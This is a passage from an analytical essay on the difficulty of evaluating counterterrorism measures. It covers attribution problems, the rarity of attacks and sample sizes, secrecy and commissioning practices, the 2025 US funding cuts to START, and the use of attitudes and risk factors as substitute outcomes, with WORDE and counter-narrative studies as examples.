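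Their other main criticism is that something other than the policy may have caused the change, which they call the attribution problem. It also affects the studies of the 1973 metal detectors. They cite a study by Wilner that compared attacks in Afghanistan before and after targeted killings but ignored other policies in force at the time. Attacks may also fall for reasons unrelated to any policy, such as when a group is quarrelling internally or saving its resources for something bigger.

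*Effective Counterterrorism*, an earlier paper by Pisoiu and van Um, used a study of Israel to illustrate both the mainstream approach and its difficulties with cause and effect. That study was *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* by Kaplan and colleagues (2005). According to Benmelech and colleagues, it found that suicide attacks tended to increase after targeted killings and decrease after arrests, and it relied only on changes over time. The example is well chosen because, as with the raid on Libya, attacks may have followed the killings only because a wave of violence was already under way. Other research that Benmelech and colleagues cite found that Israel killed more Palestinians after suicide attacks. When Benmelech and colleagues compared districts as well as months, their estimate for targeted killings was negative in one version of the model and positive in another, and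 neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The earlier study, by Kaplan and colleagues, may still be right on some points. Arrests are the measure it associated with fewer attacks, and the model used by Benmelech and colleagues leaves them out. The two studies cover some of the same violence, and each may attribute to one measure an effect that another produced.

Van Um and Pisoiu consider four remedies: better theories of how a measure works, more statistical controls, tests of each step between a measure and its effect, and quasi-experiments. They judge none of them satisfactory so far. That seems too harsh on quasi-experiments. Comparing districts, or near misses with successes, removes many of the rival explanations they list, although the drone study shows how easily such a design can fail. They also trust scholarly agreement too much. They report that most scholars agree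 that measures which infringe human rights do not work, and *Counterterrorism* (van Um and Pisoiu 2011), an earlier policy briefing, lists the ineffectiveness of force among its conclusions. But if the literature has the faults they describe, agreement within it is weak evidence. Johnston's results and those on punitive demolitions both suggest otherwise, at least on narrow measures of success.

Clearer definitions would resolve some of the disputes about drones, but they would not help evaluations in a country with two attacks a year, where the difficulty is the small number of attacks rather than which ones to count.

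### From violent places to quiet ones

A government with few attacks at home has little choice but to rely on evidence from other countries. Whether that evidence applies depends on why a measure worked there. Van Um and Pisoiu warn that a deradicalisation programme that succeeds in Saudi Arabia may not succeed in another country. They also cite several studies in which the effect of removing a leader depended on the group's age, size and structure. One of these studies suggests that removing the leader helps most against a young, hierarchical group with a personality cult and no succession plan. That finding does not apply in a country whose few attackers act alone.

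Findings on house demolitions are even harder to apply elsewhere. Demolitions require an army that controls the territory, knows where suspects live and is legally allowed to destroy a family's home. The effect also seems to depend on living near the demolished homes, since it didn't extend to the next district. Drone strikes are a special case for a different reason. Mahmood and Jetter suggest that people may react more strongly to strikes by a foreign state than to strikes by their own government.

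Johnston could test within his sample whether the effect of removing a leader varied with the type of insurgency. He found no significant difference between communist and other insurgencies, or between separatist and other ones, but this doesn't show that the effect is the same everywhere. Removing a leader raised the chance of victory over non-communist groups by about 33 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between that effect and the effect against communist groups runs from 44 points lower to 27 points higher for communist groups, so the effect against them might be nil or nearly twice as large. About a hundred campaign-years are too few to settle this, so they can hardly show what would happen in a country with no insurgency.

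If a measure that reduced attacks by 11.7% abroad had exactly the same effect in a country with two attacks a year, it would prevent about one attack every four years, which might well be worth the money. To confirm the effect at home, an evaluator would need about 540 years of data with the measure and another 540 without it. The government would therefore have to rely on the foreign result for as long as the measure lasted, with no realistic prospect of finding out if it was wrong.

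Countries with few attacks could test measures sooner by pooling their data. Twenty countries with two attacks a year have 40 between them. If all twenty adopted a measure that halved attacks, and twenty similar countries did not, the formula requires little more than a year of data. In practice it would take longer, because attacks cluster and countries differ. Governments also tend to adopt new measures just after an unusually bad year, which is normally followed by a better one whatever they do. To avoid mistaking that improvement for an effect of the measure, the countries would have to agree in advance on which of them adopt it first, preferably by lot.

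## How secrecy and commissioning limit evaluation

Many evaluations fail because of decisions that officials could make differently. A ministry may not think about evaluation until a programme is almost over, refuse to open its files to the evaluator, or keep the finished report to itself. Attacks are also too rare to use as an outcome measure, but governments cannot change that.

Lum and colleagues give three reasons for the shortage of evaluations they found. Secrecy makes information about incidents and outcomes hard to collect. The available data follow no clear standards of accuracy. Officials are also less willing to experiment than the police have become. Evaluators therefore usually start work after the event and use whatever records exist.

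The rarity of attacks would limit evaluation even without these obstacles. If a government gave an evaluator everything she asked for, she would still need decades to find out whether a measure had halved attacks in a country that has two a year. But she could find out within a year or two whether a course had changed the attitudes of 500 teenagers, so if nobody evaluates the course, the rarity of attacks is not the reason.

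### From commission to publication

Suppose an interior ministry funds a three-year mentoring programme for young men who seem likely to join a violent group. Six months before the programme ends, the ministry hires an evaluator because the contract requires a report.

An evaluator hired two years into a mentoring programme has no baseline if nobody recorded the men's attitudes at the start. She can ask them to remember, but men who like their mentor may say what they think he wants to hear. For *Improving the Evaluation of Interventions to Counter and Prevent Terrorism* (2020), written for a European Commission support programme, Glazzard reviewed 25 papers and interviewed 15 academics and evaluators. Several interviewees told him that evaluation often comes late. The evaluator then usually checks how many sessions took place, or has to work out afterwards how the programme was supposed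 to work.

The evaluator has no comparison group either. The ministry could have created one cheaply at the start by drawing lots, for example to fill 100 places from 200 suitable men. By the third year, staff have already chosen their 100, perhaps the most worrying or the most willing to talk, and nobody has kept a list of the others.

Some of Glazzard's interviewees object to assigning mentors at random because a man who doesn't get one might go on to hurt someone. Others answer that nobody knows whether such programmes help, and that no programme can treat everyone. That answer is convincing for a new programme with too few places. If staff can tell who is most dangerous, they can give those men places and assign the rest at random. One interviewee doubted that ethics was often the real obstacle, saying that funders usually don't consider a randomised trial and that, when they do, they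 reject it mostly for cost or practicality.

Many programmes also combine several measures. If participants receive mentoring, religious counselling and help finding a job, even a good comparison shows only their combined effect.

An evaluator may need to know how many of a programme's participants the police have since investigated. Machnikowski and Kozłowski (2026) interviewed 22 experts in Belgium, France and the Netherlands for *Advantages and disadvantages of the evaluation of anti-terrorist activities*. Some described agencies that restrict access to data because it is confidential or because they dislike sharing it with outsiders. The programme's own documents may not help much either. According to Glazzard, funders and the organisations they pay sometimes relabel a programme to conceal its connection to terrorism, which can also obscure how it was meant to work.

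The ministry may then decide not to publish her report. RAND's *How to evaluate counterterrorism policies and interventions* describes its inventory of 48 evaluations as a mixture of published and unpublished ones, and four of Glazzard's 15 interviewees mentioned the lack of public evaluations. Security and confidentiality are part of the explanation, but some interviewees thought that funders and implementers did not want to reveal how little their projects had achieved. Withholding reports for that reason makes programmes look better than they are, just as journals' preference for significant results does.

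Annual budgets also discourage evaluation. One of Machnikowski and Kozłowski's interviewees pointed out that governments, unlike the European Union, finance their activities a year at a time. An official who doesn't know whether a programme will exist in two years has little reason to pay for a baseline now.

### Glazzard's 22 constraints

Glazzard sorted the obstacles to evaluation into six types. The table's last column, which is not his, gives a judgement about what a determined funder could change.

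| Type | Number | Examples | Could a funder remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 4 | No agreed definition of radicalisation; development workers and security officials understand the problem differently | For a single study, yes |
| Theoretical | 5 | Attacks are rare; a non-event is hard to measure; people take many routes to violence | Mostly not |
| Technical | 3 | No standard way to collect data; few validated measures; treatment plans that differ from person to person | Partly, over several years |
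| Contextual | 3 | Political sensitivity; danger to researchers; unrelated events that affect the same outcome | Partly |
| Ethical | 2 | Danger to people who answer questions; withholding help from a comparison group | Partly |
| Programmatic | 5 | Unachievable aims; several measures at once; reluctance to share data; no money or skills for evaluation | Mostly yes |

Only the five theoretical constraints are largely beyond a funder's control, but the numbers don't measure importance. Because attacks are rare, it could be impossible to test whether a programme reduces them even if a funder removed all the other 21 constraints.

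His interviewees disagreed about how many of these problems are unique to counterterrorism. Some said several were unique or unusually severe, while others said most occur in any field that tries to prevent bad outcomes in complicated social settings. The second group seems right about most of the list. Job training and school programmes also have vague aims, missing baselines and small evaluation budgets, and aviation safety also tries to prevent rare events.

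The combination of a rare outcome and an opponent who can read the evaluation is harder to find in other fields. Unlike a study showing that a mathematics textbook doesn't work, a published study showing that airport screeners miss a certain kind of bomb can help the next bomber. Glazzard does not list this as a separate constraint, but one of Machnikowski and Kozłowski's interviewees raised the need to keep information from an adversary.

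Gang programmes are a useful comparison because they also deal with distrustful young men, violence and confidential police files. Glazzard cites a 2017 study by Davies and colleagues, who graded 126 evaluations of P/CVE programmes and 67 of programmes that help people leave gangs. They rated 30% of the gang evaluations as high quality and 15% as low. They rated none of the P/CVE evaluations as high quality and 64% as low. About 84% of the gang evaluations examined effects, compared with 49% of the P/CVE ones. So good evaluation is possible despite many of the same obstacles. But gang violence is much more common than terrorism, and P/CVE is a younger field, so it is unclear how much of the gap better commissioning would close.

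### Secrecy and the example of the police

Lum and colleagues think some of the secrecy around counterterrorism is unwarranted, and they compare it to earlier secrecy in policing. Decades ago, police agencies also believed they could not give crime data to researchers. Many later changed their minds, and Lum and colleagues say police work improved a great deal as a result. National reporting rules also gave American police forces common standards for recording crime.

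Some police forces went further and took part in experiments. In Minneapolis in the early 1980s, officers who answered calls about minor domestic assaults chose at random whether to arrest the suspect, send him away for several hours or give the couple advice. Researchers then compared how often the suspects became violent again. Randomly choosing whom to arrest is surely no easier to defend than randomly choosing who gets a mentor. Other cities repeated the experiment and got conflicting results, which no one would have discovered if only one force had been willing to try it.

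The police example is good evidence that reluctance to share data or run experiments can be overcome, but weaker evidence that counterterrorism agencies would learn as much if they overcame theirs. If a fifth of suspects would assault their partner again within six months, a trial needs roughly 230 suspects in each group to detect a halving of that rate. For attacks that one participant in 10,000 would commit, the figure was 457,000. Police experiments are also easier to start. The United States has thousands of police forces, so one interested chief is enough, as in Minneapolis, whereas a country normally has only one or two agencies that run its counterterrorism operations.

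Counterterrorism secrets can also be more dangerous to reveal than crime data. A burglar learns very little from last year's burglary figures, while revealing the name of an informant inside a terrorist group could get him killed. But evaluators rarely need that name. Benmelech and colleagues studied house demolitions with little more than dates, places and the number of attackers from each district. To test whether embassy walls work, an evaluator would need the date each embassy got its wall and a list of attacks, most of which were in the newspapers. An agency could release the wall dates without revealing where a wall is weak.

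Lum and colleagues suggest giving evaluators security clearances for more sensitive material. This would help a government learn about its own measures, but it would help others less, because a cleared evaluator may have to write a classified report that outsiders could not check.

Some secret evaluations do exist. According to Machnikowski and Kozłowski, the French army routinely reviews its counterterrorism operations abroad, and special police units in France and Belgium review theirs, but the details are classified. These reviews seem to examine what went wrong in an operation so that fewer hostages and officers die in the next one. That is valuable, but it doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without the operations. The reviews are therefore only slight evidence that governments have a hidden stock of outcome evaluations.

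### What governments ask for instead

According to Lum and colleagues, Representative Christopher Shays observed at a 2004 House hearing on counterterrorism strategies that "the proliferation of counterterrorism strategies does not necessarily mean we are any safer". He wanted strategies that led measurably towards clear goals, but GAO was asked whether the national strategies were coherent, a choice that secrecy does not explain.

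That question is much easier to answer because an auditor only has to read the strategies. She doesn't need a baseline, a comparison group or data on attacks, and officials don't have to fear that their programmes will turn out to be useless.

GAO could hardly have evaluated the effects of measures that were then about two years old. It could have used older evidence, since all seven studies in the Campbell review were already in print, but Lum and colleagues saw no sign that it did. The subcommittee could also have asked agencies to start collecting the baseline data that a later evaluation would need.

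A duty to evaluate does not solve this problem by itself. In 2009 the Dutch parliament adopted an expert committee's recommendation to evaluate counterterrorism policy. The government has since had its national strategy evaluated, intending to do so every five years. Machnikowski and Kozłowski found systematic evaluation only in the Netherlands, and they praise its influence on later strategies. But the examples they give are minor changes, such as the government renaming the strategy's "pillars" as "areas of intervention" after the first evaluation.

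Dutch inspectors did a process evaluation of the 38 measures in a 2014 action programme against jihadism. They checked whether organisations were carrying out the measures but did not try to estimate the effects, a task they considered very difficult or impossible.

Machnikowski and Kozłowski credit the Dutch system of evaluation with an important role in preventing major attacks since the killings of Pim Fortuyn in 2002 and Theo van Gogh in 2004. Supporting this claim would require estimating what would have happened without the evaluations, and they offer no such comparison. They also mention elsewhere that a gunman killed four people on a tram in Utrecht in 2019.

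One interviewee said that many staff saw the evaluation after the Utrecht shooting as an attempt to hold them to account, and that it severely hampered their institutions' work. This is a good argument for planning evaluations before anything goes wrong.

British practice also relies partly on inquiries after attacks. According to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, these inquiries interview people who responded to an attack or were supposed to prevent it. Prevent, part of the national strategy CONTEST, tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. An inquiry can find that Prevent staff missed a warning, but because inquiries only examine attacks that happened, they cannot show how many people Prevent turned away from violence or how many would have turned away without it.

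Governments probably prefer these easier exercises partly out of political fear. Machnikowski and Kozłowski suggest that a politician who has called a measure absolutely necessary does not want a study to show that it made almost no difference. That is plausible, but it is mostly an outside view of what politicians fear. Of the 22 interviewees, recruited largely through personal contacts, 15 were academics, think-tank experts or journalists, and only two were government officials.

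### Research that officials don't use

In *Evidence-Based Counterterrorism or Flying Blind?*, Freese (2014) argues that terrorism research has had little influence on policy partly because so little of it is rigorous. Freese's example is a *Foreign Affairs* debate about drone strikes. One expert stressed that the strikes had killed al-Qaeda leaders, and the other stressed recruitment and lost intelligence. Neither could offer much beyond informed opinion, so an official who read both would have had little reason to change policy.

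The way researchers and officials work also limits evaluation. A careful study can take so long that the group it describes has changed by the time it is published. At least in the 1990s, few researchers stayed with the subject. About 80% of authors in terrorism journals wrote only one article on it that decade. Officials often act soon after an attack, based on a feeling about what ought to work.

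Freese is also sceptical when officials seem to have learned something. Three American writers claimed in 2011 that the United States had abandoned coercive interrogation and other tactics because of overwhelming evidence against them. Freese suspects that officials had only a general sense that things were going badly. Even if they were right, they would not have learned why the tactics failed. Freese wants security agencies to have permanent departments that evaluate their programmes and review mistakes and near misses, as hospitals do.

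Sobol and Moncrieff (2023), in *Evidence of Counterterrorism Effectiveness in Theory and Practice*, reply that this debate has focused on the people who produce evidence and neglected those who use it. They think progress is slow partly because people mean different things by effectiveness and disagree about how much proof is enough. They recommend gradual improvements, such as defining a measure's goals more clearly and explaining how it is supposed to work, and think an assessment need not be very complex to be useful.

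An official who must settle a budget by March can't do much with advice to run a ten-year trial. But evidence that is easy to use isn't necessarily reliable, as the simple count of hijackings before and after 1973 shows. The most useful simple steps are those that make a rigorous study possible later, such as writing down the programme's goal and recording a baseline. Both take little effort when a programme starts, and nobody can do either properly three years later.

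In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires large federal agencies to appoint evaluation officers and publish evaluation plans, and the government's 2021 strategy against domestic terrorism promised to fund evidence-based programmes. But *Defeating and Deterring Domestic Terrorists Through Evidence-Based Policymaking*, which discusses both, concludes that agencies have made little use of evaluation in counterterrorism.

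### American data and funding in 2025 and 2026

The supply of data seemed to be improving in the early 2010s. Chenoweth (2012) described the Global Terrorism Database, which anyone could download and then covered nearly 100,000 attacks from 1970 to 2010. She also thought that policymakers were more interested in good research than ever.

The US government cut much of its support in the spring of 2025. On 3 March the Department of Homeland Security dismissed nearly a fifth of the staff of its office for preventing terrorism and targeted violence, as ProPublica reported, and the director resigned that night. The office had awarded nearly $90 million in grants to community groups and law enforcement agencies since 2020, and some of that year's recipients did not know whether their money would continue. A programme that loses its grant halfway through usually does not complete its final round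 of measurements.

Later that month DHS cancelled nearly $20 million for 24 violence prevention projects, according to Silverman (2025) in *The Washington Post*. One was the Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) database, which had $3 million in DHS funding. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland that also runs the Global Terrorism Database, had compiled it in under a year. It covered terrorism as well as premeditated hate crimes and attacks on schools and workplaces.

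START's *Statement on the cancellation of T2V*, dated 25 March 2025, reports more than 1,800 terrorism and targeted violence events in the United States in 2023 and 2024. With about 900 events a year, an evaluator could in principle detect a fall of one fifth with roughly five months of data on each side of a nationwide measure, but would need longer in practice because most measures target only some of these events and attacks cluster. START had also planned to help the government evaluate whether its national scheme for reporting suspicious activity suited this wider range of violence, and said that it could no longer do so. START noted that the Department of Homeland Security still had a duty to collect such data under a defence law for the 2020 financial year.

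The department gave two different reasons. It told grantees by email that the work "no longer effectuates Department priorities", according to NCJA, an association for criminal justice agencies. An unnamed senior official later told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, that START's data were biased. He said, for example, that the database had falsely linked the attempt to kill Donald Trump in Pennsylvania to anti-immigration views. If START recorded motives wrongly, the errors would matter much more for a study of programmes against one ideology than for a count of all attacks, and a funder could have asked for corrections.

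By May 2025 START had lost grants worth about 40% of its annual budget. In START's *Letter from the Director*, Amy Pate wrote that the consortium had never put its data behind a paywall but was now considering subscriptions. Researchers still wanted the data. Pate (2025) reported 27,647 dataset downloads for the year, and the Global Terrorism Database was the most visited. In June 2026 START offered the T2V data for sale to academic users, who get one download and 180 days of access to an online portal (START, 2026).

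T2V survived, but it charges a fee, which is a small obstacle for a team with a large grant and a bigger one for a student or a sceptic who wants to check someone else's result. An unstable budget may do more damage than the fee. An interrupted time series is reliable only if people count attacks in the same way before and after a measure begins. If a database loses staff around the time a government introduces a new measure, recorded attacks may fall because fewer people are looking for them.

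## What is measured in place of attacks

A free and complete database of attacks would still be of little use for evaluating a course for 500 teenagers, because probably none of them would have appeared in it even without the course. Evaluators of P/CVE programmes therefore measure an intermediate outcome, such as whether the teenagers think violence can be justified, and treat an improvement as a sign that attacks have become less likely. Whether they are right depends on how the intermediate outcome is connected to violence.

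### From programme to attitude to attack

The course is meant to change attitudes and thereby reduce the number of people who attack. An evaluator can test the effect on attitudes well with a few hundred participants, especially if she assigns places at random. She usually has to rely on other research or common sense for the link between attitudes and attacks.

Measuring attitudes is a valid substitute for measuring attacks only if changing attitudes changes the number of attacks. A correlation between the two does not establish this. A young man might join a violent group because his brother belongs to it, and pick up its opinions afterwards. He would score high on any scale of radical attitudes, but talking him out of the opinions might leave him just as loyal to his brother.

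This condition failed in a well-known medical case. Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When an American trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of the others, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

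A programme can also fail without any such side effect, by changing the wrong people. In an invented example, 1,000 students take a course, and one of them would later carry out an attack.

| Attitude to political violence | Students before the course | Students after the course | Future attackers before | Future attackers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it | 900 | 940 | 0 | 0 |
| Think it is sometimes justified | 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
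| Firmly support it | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a course reduces the number of students with some sympathy for violence from 100 to 60. A randomised trial could confirm that the course caused this 40% fall, and the trial would deserve level 5 on the Scientific Methods Scale. But the course would have prevented no attacks if the 40 students who changed their minds were never going to attack anyone. This could happen even if attitudes were a good predictor of attacks, with no attacks by people who reject violence.

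The measure can mislead in the other direction too. If a mentor persuaded only the one future attacker, the number of sympathisers would fall from 100 to 99. No survey could distinguish that drop from chance, so an evaluator would report that the mentoring had no effect.

Programmes probably change mild opinions more easily than firm ones, but they would stop few attackers even if they changed both equally. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence. Even if changing someone's beliefs always prevented violence, a programme would have to change the beliefs of more than 100 such people, on average, to stop one attacker.

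The problem is greatest for programmes aimed at everyone, such as lessons for a whole school. In the protocol for their review of case management, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2023) note that several such programmes have reported good results on their own intended outcomes. The review excludes these programmes because their participants are at a "pre-risk stage", so it is often unclear how those outcomes relate to violent extremism.

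### WORDE and the feeling of being welcome

WORDE, an American programme in Montgomery County, Maryland, supplied the only study in two Campbell reviews. For one of these, *Police programmes that seek to increase community connectedness for reducing violent extremism*, Mazerolle, Eggins and colleagues (2020) obtained data from Williams, Horgan and Evans that the published evaluation leaves out.

Williams and colleagues compared 133 participants with 58 people who took part in other volunteering or multicultural activities. They surveyed everyone once, in 2015, after the participants had joined. People rated 14 statements about how they felt when they volunteered, on a seven-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Mazerolle and colleagues counted nine statements as measures of deradicalisation because these concerned a person's identity or acceptance of other cultures.

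In the table, a positive difference favours WORDE. A difference of 1 would be as large as one standard deviation of the answers.

| Subject of the statement | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from peer pressure | 0.88 | 0.56 to 1.20 |
| Being made welcome | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.78 |
| Acceptance by the group | 0.44 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| Having no fear of talking to people | 0.44 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
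| Learning about other cultures | 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.56 |
| Teamwork | 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.55 |
| Friendships that outlast the event | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.52 |
| Belonging to something larger | 0.11 | −0.20 to 0.42 |
| Friendships across races | −0.51 | −0.82 to −0.19 |

Four differences clearly favour WORDE, one clearly favours the comparison group, and the other four could be due to chance. (Mazerolle and colleagues write that six of the nine intervals include zero, but in their own table only four do.)

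The funder, the National Institute of Justice (2017), gave a far more favourable summary in *An Evaluation of a Community-Based Program to Counter Violent Extremism*. It called the programme effective and reported the intended effects on 12 of 14 outcomes, with no discernible unintended effects. According to Mazerolle and colleagues, however, the published evaluation gives results only for the participants, plus a statement that they did not differ significantly from the comparison group. The count of 12 therefore seems to come from the participants' ratings alone. The result on friendships across races also looks like an unintended effect, if the programme caused it.

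The WORDE programme may not have reduced participants' friendships with people of other races. About 92% of the participants were white, compared with 58% of the comparison group, although Williams and colleagues said they had matched the groups on race. People in a group that is 92% white have fewer chances to make friends of other races, whatever the programme does. The favourable results are just as uncertain, because without a survey at the start, nobody can tell whether WORDE made people feel accepted or whether people who already felt accepted were more likely to join and stay. Neyroud and colleagues describe the study as having a robust design and a low risk of bias, but Mazerolle and colleagues rated its risk of bias as serious, which is easier to defend.

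Even without flaws, the study would provide little evidence about violence, because none of the 14 statements mentions it. WORDE also aimed its activities at people who were active in their community and already alert to extremism. Few of them were likely to become attackers, so the programme could improve every score without changing the number of attacks.

WORDE has a more plausible way to prevent violence. Its participants are supposed to notice when a friend or relative is moving towards violence and contact someone who can help. A better intermediate outcome would therefore be how many people they referred and how many of those needed help. In separate experiments, Williams and colleagues found that fear of damaging friendships made people less willing to step in. That finding is probably more useful than the ratings to someone designing such a programme, because a referral network fails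 if nobody is willing to refer a friend.

The evaluation also produced a list of 99 indicators for use in other studies. An official at the National Institute of Justice said he hoped other evaluators would find out whether the indicators were valid, adding that they had "worked for this one program". "Worked" can only mean here that staff could collect them and that some changed in the intended direction.

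### Counter-narratives

A counter-narrative is a message meant to undermine a story that justifies violence. For example, if propaganda presents every member of another group as an enemy, a counter-narrative might tell of a member who risked his life to protect strangers. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of such messages, 12 of them randomised experiments. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for WORDE, and it shows how much easier it is to study attitudes than attacks.

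Most of the studies used university or secondary school students, and more came from North America than from any other region. Researchers usually tried to undermine a hostile picture of another group, most often by presenting people who contradicted the stereotype. Others offered a different account of events or used "inoculation", in which participants practise arguing against a message so that it persuades them less.

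On average, counter-narratives slightly reduced the risk factors that the researchers measured. Some counter-narratives made people less likely to favour their own group, less hostile to others and less inclined to see another group as a threat to their own group's survival (a "realistic threat"). Counter-narratives had no clear effect on implicit bias or on symbolic threat, the fear that another group's influence endangers one's own group's position. Counter-stereotypes, alternative accounts and inoculation all reduced the risk factors overall, while messages based on persuasion had no significant effect.

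The evidence on intentions to use violence was sparse and discouraging. Carthy and colleagues report "no effect" on these intentions in one heading but elsewhere call the evidence inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is the fairer description, because a useful effect would be very hard to detect.

Wolfowicz and colleagues put the correlation between perceived realistic threat and violent intentions at 0.26. Suppose that this correlation is entirely causal, and that a counter-narrative reduces perceived threat by 0.2 standard deviations (an invented figure, but a common size for a small effect). Through this route, violent intentions would fall by 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group for 80% power is

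$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.052^2} \approx 5{,}800$$

A typical experiment on students has far fewer than 5,800 people in each group, so it would nearly always miss an effect of this size. The calculation is also a reason for modest expectations, because the effect on intentions is even smaller if the correlation is only partly causal, and intentions are still one step away from violence.

This evidence comes from students who saw a message chosen by a researcher. People already committed to a violent group may avoid such messages or distrust whoever sends them, so the students' results may not apply to these people.

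### Which risk factors go with violence

Programmes that can't measure violence often aim to change risk factors for it. Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies, which contained 206 samples, nearly all from rich democracies. They calculated each factor's average correlation with radical attitudes (support for political violence), radical intentions (willingness to take part in it) and radical behaviour.

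In a group where half the people are unemployed and half hold radical attitudes, a correlation of 0.05 means that 52.5% of the unemployed and 47.5% of the others hold such attitudes. With a correlation of 0.30, the shares are 65% and 35%. Wolfowicz and colleagues call correlations below 0.10 very small, those from 0.10 to 0.30 small, those from 0.30 to 0.50 moderate, and higher ones large. In the table, "n.s." marks an estimate not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a dash means they give no estimate.

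| Factor | Radical attitudes | Radical intentions | Radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education | −0.07 | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.19 |
| Being an immigrant | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.22 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Religious conversion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 (n.s.) |
| Experience of discrimination | 0.08 | 0.06 | – |
| Weak integration into society | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
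| Seeing another group as a realistic threat | 0.35 | 0.26 | – |
| Belief that one's own group is superior | 0.34 | 0.37 | – |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | – | 0.28 |
| Friends who break the law or support radicalism | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Earlier imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that some of the factors most central to risk assessment and prevention are relatively weakly related to radicalisation. Social background, which researchers study most often, generally has the weakest relationship. Factors that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control or a criminal record, tend to have stronger ones. Wolfowicz and colleagues also criticise risk assessment tools that weight every factor equally, because these can classify many harmless people as dangerous.

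The table also shows the risk of using attitudes as a substitute for behaviour, since some factors are related to one and not the other. Converts to a religion are somewhat more likely to hold radical attitudes, but there is no sign that they are more likely to act on them. Unemployment and being male are both more strongly related to behaviour than to attitudes. For being male, the correlation is 0.10 with attitudes and 0.39 with behaviour. The table has no behavioural estimates for perceived threat and group superiority, which are closely related to what counter-narratives changed.

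A strong correlation does not make a factor a good target either. Earlier imprisonment has the largest correlation with radical behaviour, but mentoring cannot undo it. Friendships and self-control can change, but Wolfowicz and colleagues say that their correlations do not show that changing a factor would change radicalisation. Of the 206 samples, 186 came from surveys or records that captured people at a single point in time. Most of the nine samples followed over time had too short a gap between measurements to show that the factor came before the radicalisation.

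The correlation of 0.30 between radical attitudes and behaviour may be a poor guide to how well attitudes predict terrorism in the general population. If only one person in 1,000 acted violently, violent people would have to score about ten standard deviations above everyone else on radical attitudes to produce a correlation that high, which is hardly possible. Violence must have been much more common in these samples. Wolfowicz and colleagues counted violence short of terrorism, including attacks on property, and several of the studies they used compared groups of known extremists.

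The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from a small correlation. Suppose one person in 1,000 commits an attack, and future attackers score one standard deviation higher on average than other people, which is a large gap. The correlation between score and attack would be only about 0.03. Yet if scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, someone two standard deviations above the average would be about seven times as likely to attack as an average person. A very small correlation with a rare act can therefore still help in deciding whom to help first, but it would be much less useful for predicting who will attack, because nearly everyone with a high score would not.

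### Testing each step of the chain

When no comparison group is possible, some evaluators use theory-based evaluation. They write down the steps by which a programme should work and look for evidence of each one. For a mentoring programme, the steps might be that staff find men in contact with a recruiter, and that the men keep seeing their mentor, come to trust him, break off contact with the recruiter, and don't become violent.

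The case for this approach is strongest for programmes that an evaluator could never randomise, such as a national strategy or a service for a dozen people with very different problems. Lewis and colleagues note that suitable outcomes in case management vary from client to client. Progress may mean finding a job for one man and leaving an online group for another. An average attitude score would hide both changes, but an evaluator who follows each man's plan can check whether the expected change took place.

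Theory-based evaluation is good at finding failures. Suppose a programme uses mentors to draw men away from a recruiter. If the mentors met only volunteers who had never heard of the recruiter, an evaluator can tell without a comparison group that the programme could not have worked as intended. She can also identify which step failed. If the men came to trust their mentors but kept seeing the recruiter, training mentors to win trust is unlikely to help.

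Finding that each step happened on schedule is much weaker evidence of success, because every step can happen for some other reason. A man may stop seeing the recruiter because the police arrested the recruiter, because he fell in love, or because he grew bored.

Careful evaluators answer that some evidence is much more likely if the programme worked. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that a man left because of his mentor or for some other reason. She learns that he left within a year. If she would expect this in 80% of cases where the mentor was the cause and 60% of cases where he wasn't, her confidence that the mentor was the cause rises only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose she finds a private message in which the man tells the recruiter that his mentor changed his mind. If such a message turns up in 20% of cases where the mentor was the cause and 2% of cases where he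 wasn't, it alone would raise her confidence from 50% to 91%.

This is a reasonable answer, but evidence of the second kind is rare and often secret. Evaluators often have to rely on interviews with staff and participants, who usually know what the programme was supposed to achieve. Evaluators can also adjust the theory after seeing the results, so they should write down the steps and the expected evidence before they begin.

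Even a convincing private message can show only why one man left the group, not whether he would otherwise have attacked anyone. Theory-based evaluation can therefore support a claim about an intermediate outcome, such as leaving a group, but the link between that outcome and attacks remains as uncertain as the link between attitudes and attacks in a randomised trial.

### What would validate an intermediate outcome

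The simplest check on an attitude scale is whether it predicts violence. Researchers could record people's scores, wait several years and link their names to arrests or convictions. If high scorers are no more likely than others to offend, the scale is a poor basis for judging a programme. Even if they are more likely to offend, researchers still wouldn't know whether lowering the scores would reduce offending. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, for example, but some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

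A better check requires trials that measure both attitudes and later violence. Suppose 20 randomised trials of different programmes showed that the programmes that improved attitudes most also reduced violence most, and that those that left attitudes unchanged did not reduce it. Evaluators would then have good reason to rely on attitudes in the next trial. Medical researchers test substitute measures in a similar way.

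The obstacle is again the number of participants, because a trial needs tens of thousands when violence is rare. Trials with people who have already served a sentence for extremist offences would need fewer. If 5% of them would commit another such offence without help (an invented figure), a trial would need roughly 900 people in each group to detect a halving of that rate. Recruiting that many would still require several countries to cooperate. Even then, a scale that works for released prisoners might not work for schoolchildren.

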